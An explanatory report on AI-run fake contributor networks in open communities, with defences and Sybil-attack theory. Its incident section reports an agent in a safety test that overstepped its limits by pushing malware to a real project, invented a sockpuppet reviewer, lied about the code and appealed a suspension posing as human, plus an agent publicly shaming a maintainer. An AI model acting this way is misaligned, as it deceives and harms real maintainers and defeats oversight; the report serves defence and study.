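# Defending open collaborative communities against networks of AI-run fake contributors

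## What are fake contributor networks, and what do they want?

A fake contributor network is a set of accounts that one person or organisation runs while presenting them to a community as independent members. Open communities are exposed to this because they accept work from strangers who pick their own names. They include Wikipedia, most open-source software projects, and peer-to-peer networks such as Tor, where volunteers' computers pass along other people's internet traffic to hide where it comes from. Running a believable fake member used to take a lot of human labour, which limited how many one party could maintain. Programs built on language models can now do much of that labour.

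An open collaborative community is a group that makes or runs something together and lets anyone on the internet contribute without first checking who they are. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, a 2011 tutorial by Yu, contrasts such systems with closed ones like an airline's reservation network, where an administrator adds every machine by hand and every user corresponds to a known person. The lack of an identity check lets volunteers join an open community freely, but it also lets one party pose as fifty contributors, which would be hard in a closed system.

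### How a stranger's work gets accepted

Wikipedia editors mostly accept changes by not objecting to them. When someone corrects the date of a battle, for example, the new date needs no prior approval, and under Wikipedia's consensus policy it counts as agreed until another editor disputes or undoes it.

Software projects review changes before accepting them. Contributors to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, submit code changes as pull requests. A maintainer, a project member who decides which changes go in, reviews each request and then merges or closes it. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post by one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, the project now also requires a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understand it.

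Tor relies largely on measurement and waiting. *The lifecycle of a new relay* (Tor Project, 2013) describes the first weeks of a relay, a volunteer's machine that carries users' traffic. For about three days, it carries almost no traffic while other computers test its speed. It then serves only as the middle step of users' three-step paths. From day eight, it can qualify as a "guard", the first step, which sees where a user connects from. Exit relays, the last step, have had an easier start. *Lifecycle of a Tor exit* (Gus, GeKo and Hiro, 2026), a policy which Tor has accepted, would make new exit relays spend four days in lesser roles first.

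A fake Wikipedia editor has to get edits past later readers, a fake programmer has to convince a particular person, and the operator of a fake relay mostly has to keep it working properly and wait.

### Sockpuppets, Sybil identities, operators and agents

Wikipedians call an extra account a sockpuppet if its owner hides the link to their other account in order to mislead people. The deception matters more than the number of accounts. Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, the default is one account per editor, but editors may have a second one, for example to use on public computers or to edit under a pseudonym if their family would object to the articles they work on. They may not use two accounts in one discussion as if they were two people. Sanctions apply to the person, whichever account they used to break the rules.

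Computer scientists use a broader term, Sybil identity, for one of many identities that a single party presents to a system as if they were separate parties. Using such identities is a Sybil attack. The name dates from 2002, when the researcher John Douceur took it from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. The term covers machines as well as personas, so forty Tor relays with one hidden owner are Sybil identities even though none of them writes messages to anyone.

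Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an AI agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps by itself. Here, the steps might be opening an account, writing a patch and answering the reviewer's questions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an account or agent and can be held responsible for it.

### Floods, declared agents and covert networks

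Much of what maintainers complained about in 2026 was a different problem, a flood of poor AI-written submissions from real people acting separately and under their own names. Neil (2026), a maintainer, guesses in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that they want credit to help them get jobs. GitHub, which hosts most open-source work, displays each user's contributions, and recruiters look at them. A job-seeker can ask a model to list interesting projects, find faults in them and open pull requests, without ever having used the software.

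AI agents that identify themselves as such are different from fake contributors. Wikipedia has long allowed bots if the owner links the bot's account to their own and the community approves the bot. OpenAI's agents ignored that rule when they tried to edit Wikipedia, as Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). An undeclared agent becomes part of a fake contributor network only when its operator also runs other accounts and presents them all as independent.

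That covert network is the hardest of these to deal with, partly because its members have a strong incentive to send good work. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, distinguishes the problem of volume from the problem of trust. Letting fewer outsiders open pull requests reduces the volume, but it would not have prevented the malicious releases in the xz backdoor or the Shai-Hulud worm, which came from developer accounts their projects already trusted.

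Researchers who study political influence campaigns use a related term, "malicious AI swarm". *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying their tone, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from older botnets and from AI-assisted campaigns led by people. A fake contributor network can be any of these. It can even be one person who runs five accounts and uses a chatbot for drafting, and a maintainer may be unable to tell that person from a swarm.

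### Votes, privileges and reviewers' time

The most obvious use of fake accounts is to add numbers, either to win votes or to make a minority view look like the consensus. The fakes have to outnumber only the people who take part, who are usually a small share of the membership. According to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013), even a very popular item in a recommendation system draws votes from about 1% of honest users. In a system with 100,000 honest users, 1,001 fake accounts could therefore outvote the 1,000 who vote. In a talk-page dispute among six editors, seven fake accounts would be enough. Wikipedia's policy also covers a less obvious tactic, the "strawman" account, which argues for the side its operator opposes so offensively or irrationally that onlookers turn against it.

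Privileges are more valuable than votes, and a single account can hold them. In a software project, the target is commit access, the right to change the code directly. On Wikipedia, it is administrator rights, which is why candidates must disclose their earlier accounts, either publicly or to the arbitration committee. In an anonymity network, it is control of the relays that carry traffic. Mohaisen and Kim note that controlling two relays on the same path is in theory enough to match a sender to a receiver. The other fake accounts help by vouching for the one seeking the privilege or by pressuring anyone who opposes it. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused to approve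 the code.

Operators may also want to use up reviewers' time. Gus and colleagues describe the pursuit of malicious exit relays as a game of "whack-a-mole" that takes significant staff effort at a small non-profit, even though the team can often block an attacker before much harm follows. An operator may simply want to wear a project down. Exhaustion could also help the operator reach its other goals, since a tired maintainer probably checks less and may welcome an offer to share the work. Honest people who send bad patches tire maintainers too, so a covert network can benefit from exhaustion it did not cause.

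### What a convincing fake member costs

Before language models, running fake members took labor, equipment and time. Someone had to write each member's messages in a distinct voice, know the subject well enough to contribute usefully, and look in most days to answer questions. Someone also had to coordinate the accounts so that they didn't contradict their own histories or echo one another. Each account needed its own network address and preferably its own device, because shared ones link accounts together. The operator also had to wait for each account to build up some age, since communities trust new accounts with little.

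A US military contract provides a rare official figure for how many fake identities one person could manage with purpose-built software. Common Dreams (2011) reported that Central Command was buying software to let up to 50 service members each control up to 10 false identities with convincing backgrounds and histories. The full staff could therefore run at most 500 personas.

Agents greatly reduce the first four of these burdens, most obviously writing. In software the main barrier was expertise, and Neil's account of job-seekers patching projects they have never used shows how far agents have lowered it, at least for small fixes. Agents can also run around the clock, which Schroeder and colleagues expect will let swarms settle into communities over long periods. They write that one adversary could coordinate thousands of personas, with schedules and styles different enough to evade detectors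 that look for accounts behaving alike. Their paper is largely a forecast. Each of these tasks is an ordinary use of current agents, but a network would have to do them all well at once to operate this way for years inside a collaborative project.

Internet addresses and devices cost the same as before, which was never very much for a serious attacker. Yu points out that a rule of one account per address fails against anyone who controls a block of addresses, and locks out honest people who share a connection. Mohaisen and Kim add that criminals with networks of hijacked computers have addresses all over the world. Still, getting addresses leaves traces. AISI's staff caught their agent because it used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and the unusual traffic set off an alarm.

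Account age is the obstacle that agents weaken least, because no model can make an account age faster. But an operator can take over an old account. Wikipedia's policy uses the word "sleepers" for disused accounts that somebody revives as a different person. An operator can also age many accounts side by side. Yu notes a similar weakness in the computational puzzles that some systems set as an entry test. Unless all identities must solve them at the same moment, even an attacker with weak machines can solve many over time. Waiting limits an operator only if each day of it takes money or effort, and agents have reduced the amount needed.

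A rough, illustrative calculation shows by how much; its only sourced number is the contract's 10 personas per person. At that ratio, an operator who wants to keep 20 personas credible for two years needs two people working full time, or 7,200 hours if a working year has 1,800. That is about half an hour per persona per day, which seems plausible for chat but low for anyone posing as a programmer. The calculation for agents assumes one supervisor who spends two hours a week on all 20 personas.

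| Over two years, 20 personas | People | Agents with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 7,200 | 208 |
| Wages at $40 an hour (assumed) | $288,000 | $8,320 |
| Model use at $1 per persona per day (assumed) | none | $14,600 |
| Addresses and devices at $10 per persona per month (assumed) | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Total | $292,800 | $27,720 |
| Calendar time | two years | two years |

The dollar totals depend heavily on the price of model use, and the two columns would be equal at about $19 per persona per day. The drop in hours is more reliable. One person could put in 208 hours as a hobby, whereas the human version requires paid staff and at least one other person who keeps the secret. Addresses and devices rise from under 2% of the budget to about 17%. Defenders who want to make fake members expensive again have the most to gain from raising the costs that agents have not reduced.

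### Prevention, detection and tolerance

Prevention means keeping fake identities out or making them harder to create. In its strict form, a central authority matches every account to a credential that a person can hold only once. Mohaisen and Kim, following Douceur's results, call this potentially the only method that can eliminate Sybil attacks, but many open communities have no such authority and would not want one. Milder forms include entry tests and waiting periods. Yu thought the usual tests would deter only casual attackers, and in 2011 already found people offering to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to prove a user is human) for a few dollars.

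Detection is the attempt to identify fakes after they have joined. Wikipedia's CheckUser tool, for example, lets a few trusted users see the network addresses behind accounts. It can show a technical link between two accounts but can never rule one out. Every detector also misses some fakes and flags some honest members. Yu considers it acceptable for a system to mislabel up to a fifth of its honest members, since a peer-to-peer backup service that distrusts 20% of its good machines loses only 20% of its capacity. That reasoning doesn't apply to people, because a project that accused one in five honest newcomers of being fake would soon have few newcomers. Tor's planned delay for exit relays combines detection with prevention, since it makes throwaway relays less worthwhile and gives scanners four days to examine a machine before it handles outgoing traffic.

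Tolerance tries to make the fakes useless without labelling them. The aim, as Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues state it in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, is that the number of actions a human user can take should not depend on how many identities that user has. They describe a voting scheme, SumUp, that assigns limited credit to the trust links between members and counts a vote only if it can reach the vote collector along links with credit left. A hundred fakes behind one link therefore have to share that link's credit. Wikipedia has a low-technology version, in which editors are supposed to decide disputes by the quality of the arguments under policy and may give little weight to a crowd of new accounts that all hold the same opinion.

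Tolerance of this kind works best against an operator who wants numbers. It does much less against one who wants privileges, because the damage comes from a single account using powers the community granted it, and limiting the other nineteen accounts does not remove those powers.

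## What have AI-run accounts already done?

In 2026, AI agents opened accounts on GitHub and Wikipedia, got some of their work accepted, and argued with people who turned their work down. One agent, during a safety test at AISI, invented a second reviewer to vouch for its own malicious code. This case is the most serious described here and the best documented, because AISI had a full record of what the agent did.

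### A malicious patch and its invented supporters

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI tested how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

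The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* traces it to a coincidence. When Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms from the fictional network, the results included two developers and a code repository with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a machine inside the test network would download this project's software, so malicious code in the project would get it into the network. It opened a GitHub account and sent the project malicious code hidden in what looked like a normal bug fix.

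The first person to notice was an outsider, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer that it was malware. The agent denied this from its first account, then posted from a second, posing as an unconnected user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that the agent delayed the second comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

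The agent also emailed both maintainers under other invented names. When the warning remained in place, it edited its earlier posts and falsely claimed that the malware was a development accident. The maintainer closed the pull request.

Having two accounts agree with each other in one discussion is an old form of sockpuppetry. The agent created both accounts during the run, so neither could have been more than 34.5 hours old when one endorsed the other. The incident therefore doesn't show how an agent would fare with accounts that had two years of good work behind them. The maintainer and Demir also didn't need to work out who was behind the accounts, because the code alone was reason enough to reject the request. AISI's staff noticed the run separately, when its Tor traffic set off an alarm, and shut everything down within an hour. They later wrote that in several cases the margin between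 failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

Agents in other runs cooperated differently, by sharing accounts. AISI had kept the runs separate, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. Gooding describes one account that passed between several runs, and a shared repository that agents used as a message board. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. This was the reverse of a Sybil attack, since many agents took turns using one account. An account's past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour if a different agent can take it over at any time.

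AISI had made the test deliberately permissive. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and no dedicated monitor watched the runs live. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards overstepping, but it found that in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

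The public cannot use these models in this configuration, and AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user's agent would do the same. The incident is better evidence of ability, because a current model invented a false reviewer, gave it a plausible voice and chose when it would appear, all without anyone suggesting it.

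### Why the agent kept going

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. The main uncertainty was whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real, since its reasoning referred to them as "personas".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The team took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With each edited summary, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test, and also let it continue the task in a simulation without internet access.

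After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, on evidence that couldn't support this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file didn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and called this "motivated reasoning". In many other samples, the model attacked without considering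 real-world harm at all.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accompanied AISI's study. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the newer model improved partly because it recognises that it may be in an alignment test. If so, the improvement may be smaller in a real project. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

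Maintainers can learn little from asking a suspected agent about its intentions, because a model can correctly say that an action is wrong and then take it. The case also weakens an assumption behind most descriptions of sockpuppetry, that somebody wanted the fake accounts to exist. AISI didn't want them and helped to remove them as soon as it knew. A hostile operator would presumably have let the agent try again under another name, which the agent had already considered doing.

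### A public attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a change meant to make it slightly faster. A volunteer maintainer closed the pull request because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then researched the maintainer's past contributions and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of gatekeeping out of ego and fear of competition. On The Shamblog, the maintainer described this as an attempt to shame a volunteer into accepting the code.

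The request stayed closed, and the agent later posted an apology. Its owner was unknown at first, but someone then wrote anonymously to the maintainer, claiming to have set up the agent as a social experiment.

This was a single account that openly identified itself as an agent, not a network of fake contributors. It is relevant here because the agent looked for personal material to use against a maintainer who refused code, and such maintainers are the main obstacle for anyone trying to get bad code in. A dozen accounts posing as separate users could make the same complaint look as if the community had lost confidence in the maintainer. A volunteer would find that much harder to dismiss than one angry post by a self-described machine.

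### Edits that Wikimedia attributed to OpenAI

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into agents run by OpenAI. Greig reports that the agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages, but the edits were never published. Some were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool as a relay for fetching data from other sites. Agents tried something similar with Etherpad, a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts, and failed.

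Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad. The Foundation found no sign that this led to coordination. It also found that OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The agents seem to have used Wikipedia as a tool. Nothing in the Foundation's findings suggests that they were trying to change what articles say or gain standing among editors, so the case is a weak example of infiltration. But it does show how hard detection can be. The Foundation started looking only after reports of OpenAI agents misbehaving elsewhere, and it complained about how much effort the search took. Most volunteer projects lack the paid security staff that the Foundation has.

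### Accounts that did passable work

The remaining cases did less damage, but they look more like the early career of a convincing fake member.

An account named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories in about two weeks, and maintainers merged some of them. According to Socket, a software-security company, the agent then emailed a maintainer to offer its services, introducing itself as an autonomous AI agent and citing its merged work as credentials. The pull requests were harder to recognize as an AI's work than the email, because each project received only about one, a small fix from a newcomer. Somebody would have had to look across many projects to notice that one contributor was opening about seven a day.

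The accepted changes matter most, because projects judge newcomers largely by their past contributions, and the agent built such a record in two weeks. The same record would have been just as useful to a covert operator if the agent had not disclosed that it was an AI.

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of the account's new articles as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. Volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognised the writing as AI-generated. When they raised this with the account, it replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a program for running agents autonomously. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write new articles from scratch, and an editor blocked the account.

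After it was blocked, the agent could still write on its own talk page, as blocked users usually can. When the editor who had blocked it returned to ask about its purpose, it answered at length and named a person as its operator. Another editor then posted a string of text designed to make Claude-based systems stop. The string had stopped the agent once before, but this time the agent complained about the editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. Editors searching GitHub found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. An administrator-level restriction on the talk page ended the exchange on Wikipedia, but the agent kept writing about it in a blog and on a social network for AI agents.

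Editors could make little use of the name the agent gave, because they could not tell whether it was the right person and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing who its users are. An agent's own statements are therefore an unreliable way to find its operator, even when the agent appears willing to help.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid its real location. It did not disclose that it was an agent. It stopped when editors challenged it, and they blocked it. The Wikipedian judged that neither account was sophisticated or hard to catch.

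### How much of the swarm forecast has happened

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, forecast political persuasion on a much larger scale than any of these cases. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large influence operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to learn from their mistakes. They expect swarms of AI agents to map a community's social ties, approach its members in their own idiom, test many versions of a message and keep whichever works. This would create a "synthetic consensus", in which people change their minds because so many seemingly independent people agree.

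Their definition of a malicious AI swarm has five elements, and the 2026 cases match them unevenly.

| Element of the definition | Nearest case in 2026 | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | TomWikiAssist kept one name and referred back to earlier disputes | One account, over a matter of weeks |
| Shared aims with varied tone and content | Mythos 5 argued from two GitHub accounts in one discussion | A handful of identities, for less than two days |
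| Adaptation to responses in real time | Mythos 5 brought in a false reviewer after Demir's warning | Clear match |
| Little human oversight | AISI's agents worked without step-by-step direction | Clear match, in a test |
| Use of several platforms | Mythos 5 used GitHub, email and a file-transfer service | Clear match |

Mythos 5 comes closest, since it showed four of the elements in a single run. It lacked persistence, which may be the most important element for open communities because trust there builds up over months. The table also leaves out the word "malicious". No person in the AISI case intended harm to the project.

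None of these cases is a confirmed covert network of AI-run contributors directed by people. None shows the larger harms in the forecast either, such as one adversary running thousands of personas, or agents that become established in a community and slowly shift its norms. Schroeder and colleagues say that whether those harms occur will depend partly on platform design and incentives. There are now real examples of the separate abilities, but we can only infer whether anyone has combined them and can keep using them together for a year without a mistake.

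### Why the known cases are open or clumsy

People learned of these agents mainly because the agents drew attention to themselves, so this record doesn't show that AI-run accounts generally give themselves away. MJ Rathbun had a website that identified it as an agent. Kai Gritun introduced itself by email, and TomWikiAssist answered truthfully when editors brought up its writing. HermeneuticMind ignored warnings until somebody reported it. An agent that did none of these things would be much less likely to appear in this record.

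This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 careless agents and 100 careful ones, and communities catch 90% of the careless agents but only 2% of the careful ones. Only two of the 92 known agents would be careful. A random sample of six known agents would have about an 88% chance of including no careful ones, compared with 100% if careful agents did not exist. Six known cases that all involve careless agents therefore barely help to establish whether there are many hidden agents or none.

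The AISI incident is a partial exception, because the agent tried to hide. It became known as an AI case through its operator's disclosure. Demir and the maintainer had identified malware, and AISI and GitHub later notified the users the agent had dealt with. Without that disclosure, the project would probably have blamed a human attacker. Some past attacks attributed to unknown people may therefore have involved agents, and a count of known AI cases would miss them.

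Investigators can miss incidents even when they have complete records. AISI reviewed 212,840 messages to establish what had happened in its 122 runs, and it could also read the models' reasoning. Anthropic, investigating separate incidents, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cyber tests, but missed a group that later turned out to contain a fourth incident. An outside community has only the public posts and whatever technical data its platform retains.

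The selection problem doesn't show that hidden networks exist. An attack that goes ahead tends to leave damage that somebody eventually investigates, as happened with the xz backdoor, so the absence of a known AI-run attack of that kind is some evidence that few have been completed. It is much weaker evidence about networks that are still waiting. Agents have only recently become able to get code merged without help, so an operator who planned to spend two years earning trust with them would not have finished yet.

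## Why can an open network not stop one party posing as many?

Members of an open network can judge strangers only by what they send. They can be sure that two strangers are separate parties only if the two together do something that one party could not do alone, and a party with enough machines, money or patience often can do it alone. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) formalized this problem in four short proofs. The proofs concern computers, but the reasoning applies to any group that admits strangers by testing them or by asking members to vouch for them.

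### Douceur's four results

In Douceur's model, a computer must decide which of the names contacting it belong to separate parties. It receives only messages, over a channel that anyone can use, and anyone can invent as many names as they like. The model otherwise favors the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can overload the channel. Real networks are harder to defend, which strengthens the negative results.

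The computer can require each name to complete a task that uses up a limited resource. A common task is to find a number that, when combined with a random value and put through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result ending in a certain number of binary zeros. The solver has to use trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer still takes a single calculation.

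Douceur first shows that a party with r times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as r members, rounded down, because any test of resources has to be easy enough for that weakest member to pass. If an old laptop needs 60 seconds to solve a puzzle and an attacker's server is 50 times as fast, the server can answer for 50 names in the same minute. A harder puzzle would slow both machines by the same factor, so it would shut out the laptop without reducing the server's advantage.

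The tests must also happen simultaneously, or the attacker can reuse the same resources for the next name. At one puzzle a minute, even the old laptop could get 1,440 names accepted in a day and more than half a million in a year. Storage is a partial exception, because the computer can give each name a large block of unique data to store and keep requesting random pieces of it for as long as the name remains a member. This would eventually expose an attacker who reuses disk space, but it would also fill most of every honest member's disk.

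Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If the network accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, an attacker who holds q identities can admit as many more as it likes. If q is three, the same three fakes can vouch for a fourth identity and a thousandth. Raising q to ten means that the attacker must get ten fakes through the resource test, after which those ten can vouch for the rest. A group of f attackers can always get enough identities to do this if their combined resources equal those of q + f members with the minimum resources. The extra f allows for unused capacity, since a machine 1.9 times as strong as the minimum still passes the test only once.

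Douceur's last result shows that an attacker can gain extra identities when members test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 100 honest members, a newcomer needs five vouches to enter, and each member runs tests whenever they like. An attacker with one minimal machine can present a different name to each of 20 groups of five, one group after another, and get all 20 names accepted. A system that could survive a fifth of its identities being hostile could then survive only 1% of its actual participants being so.

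### What a trusted authority would need

Without an authority, a network could limit each party to one identity only if three conditions all held. All parties would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same moment, and each identity would need more vouches than there are hostile parties in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large network can assume or enforce these conditions. The remaining option is a trusted authority that ties each identity to one party.

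The proofs don't show that any particular authority can do this. It would need to recognise applicants it had already dealt with, avoid issuing duplicates through error or bribery, and have members' trust. Its credentials would raise further problems, including resale.

Some networks implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a shared storage system that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address. Its protection against fake identities therefore depended on the bodies that hand out addresses, and a proposed privacy feature that let machines change their addresses would have weakened that protection. Similarly, a software project that trusts accounts with a verified phone number depends on how easily phone companies issue numbers.

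Douceur's conclusion is about whether a network can guarantee that no party is posing as many. It doesn't settle how much money or effort a network can make an attacker spend on fake identities, or how many of them it can find. Those are the practical questions for communities that reject a central authority.

### How AI agents change the price of entry tests

*A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Patel, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "resource burning" for tests that make participants verifiably spend a resource. How AI agents affect these tests depends heavily on which resource participants have to spend.

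Computational puzzles cost the same whether a person or an agent runs the account, because the expense is hardware and electricity. Their main drawback is that honest members pay too. In simulations of one scheme, SybilControl, each member's neighbours set it a new puzzle every five seconds, even when nobody was attacking. Patel and colleagues describe a later design by Gupta and colleagues that varies the difficulty of the entry puzzle and retests everyone whenever the membership changes by a set proportion. If the attacker spends at a rate T and honest members join at a rate J, the defence costs roughly √(TJ) + J. With T at 10,000 and J at 100, the cost is 1,100, ignoring constant factors. If the attacker quadruples its spending, the cost rises only to 2,100. This is good protection against a flood of fake accounts, but an operator who wants two fake reviewers can easily afford two puzzles.

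CAPTCHAs use human effort as the scarce resource. AI could replace that effort, but it can't make solving CAPTCHAs much cheaper, since people were already doing it for less than a cent each in 2011. AI agents matter much more for longer tasks, such as writing a useful patch or answering a reviewer's questions for several weeks, which test effort even though communities never designed them to.

AI agents don't create network addresses, but their operators can rent or steal them. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a service that routes customers' traffic through other people's home connections (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Security firms had linked the service to a network of at least two million hijacked devices. To a website, traffic routed through such a device looks like it comes from the household that owns it.

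A community could also ask each member to deposit money (a "stake") that they would lose for misconduct. Agents don't make a deposit any cheaper. At $200 an account, 20 fakes would tie up $4,000. If the community refunds deposits after a trial period, the timing problem returns, because the operator can use the same $200 for one account after another. The deposit has to stay in place as long as the account has any privileges, and that would keep out many volunteers with little money.

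For communities of people, the most important resource was human time. Nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, so time came closer than computing power to meeting Douceur's condition that participants have nearly equal resources. The ratio r in Douceur's first result used to be small for time, but it can grow with the operator's budget now that agents can do much of the work.

### Fake nodes in file-sharing networks

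In file-sharing networks, the position of fake identities can matter more than their number. Networks such as BitTorrent can spread an index of files over their members' computers, with each computer holding the entries closest to its own identifier. A search passes from one computer to another until it reaches the right entry. Patel and colleagues explain that a single hostile computer on that route can drop the request or change the answer. In an eclipse attack, all of a user's neighbours are fake, so their operator controls everything the user sees of the network. Fake nodes can also offer malware under the title of a popular film, or strain the network by constantly joining and leaving.

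The number of fake identities an attack needs depends on the network's design. One analysis in the survey estimates that blocking access to chosen content takes many identities, so even a small charge for each would deter most attackers. Tor's index of hidden websites was much easier to attack. Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Characterizing Sybils in the Tor Network*, note that six relays were enough to take a site offline, because an attacker could keep generating identity keys until some landed beside the site's entry. Tor had about 7,000 relays at the time.

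A defence proposed by Scheideler and Schmid lets two members exchange messages through computers that all joined before they did, so fakes that flood in later can't interfere. The scheme works only if nobody can forge join dates, and it doesn't protect against fakes that joined early and waited.

### How sybilhunter searched nine years of Tor records

Running a Tor relay is itself an unusually good resource test. A relay uses bandwidth and computing power all the time, so an operator can't reuse the same capacity for 100 relays in turn. By 2016 Tor also accepted at most two relays per internet address, and users' software never chose two relays from the same large block of addresses for one path. These rules make a big network of fake relays expensive, but they don't stop someone willing to pay for it.

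Winter and colleagues therefore built sybilhunter, a program that looks for relays with a common owner. They ran it on about 100 gigabytes of public records, including hourly lists of all running relays from October 2007 to January 2016. It used four signals:

- **Arrivals and departures.** The program calculated what share of each hourly list was new since the previous hour, and what share had left. If 140 of 7,000 relays were new, the value would be 0.02. A sudden rise could mean that one operator had switched on many machines together.
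- **Uptime.** It turned each relay's history into a sequence of online and offline hours, then grouped relays with similar sequences. In 2012 this revealed about 100 relays in Russia and Germany that were online for nine hours and offline for fifteen every day.
- **Identity keys.** It listed the addresses whose relays changed keys most often. A group of 88 Amazon addresses had each changed keys 24 times, probably for a research project on Tor's hidden websites.
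- **Configuration.** Starting from one suspicious relay, it ranked all the others by how few characters someone would have to change to turn one relay's name, address, port and other settings into the other's.

The paper describes 20 groups, including probable botnets, academic experiments and relays that stole Bitcoin payments. The largest, in December 2014, had 4,615 relays in Google's cloud. Sybilhunter missed six of the seven groups that tampered with users' traffic. A separate tool, exitmap, found them by requesting pages through every exit relay and checking whether the replies had been altered. In one of these groups, the relays had joined gradually and shared few settings, so the identical attack was the only evidence that they belonged together.

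The configuration search was also much better at finding relays whose operators weren't hiding the link between them. When Winter and colleagues tested it on openly declared "families" of relays, 66% of searches found every other member of the family. On groups of malicious exit relays, no search found the whole group, and most found between 30% and 60% of it. These results are probably too favourable, because the team could test the search only on groups it already knew about.

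Unusual patterns often had innocent causes. The biggest jump in departures, 822 relays in August 2008, came from a change in the format of Tor's own lists. With a practical alarm setting, Sybilhunter would have raised 181 alerts in 2015, or one every two days. Staff could investigate that many, but the researchers had no way to calculate how many were false. Sybilhunter also couldn't determine the purpose of a group of relays, so Tor had to risk either exposing users to an attack or losing useful bandwidth.

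### KAX17 and the copied relays of 2025

A later case shows how long a well-funded operator can last. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* describes KAX17, a group that a researcher called Nusenu traced back to 2017. At its peak, KAX17 ran more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays, using more than 50 hosting networks. At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 relay and a 35% chance of having one as the middle relay. Nobody has established who ran the group or why, though Nusenu suspected it was trying to identify Tor's users.

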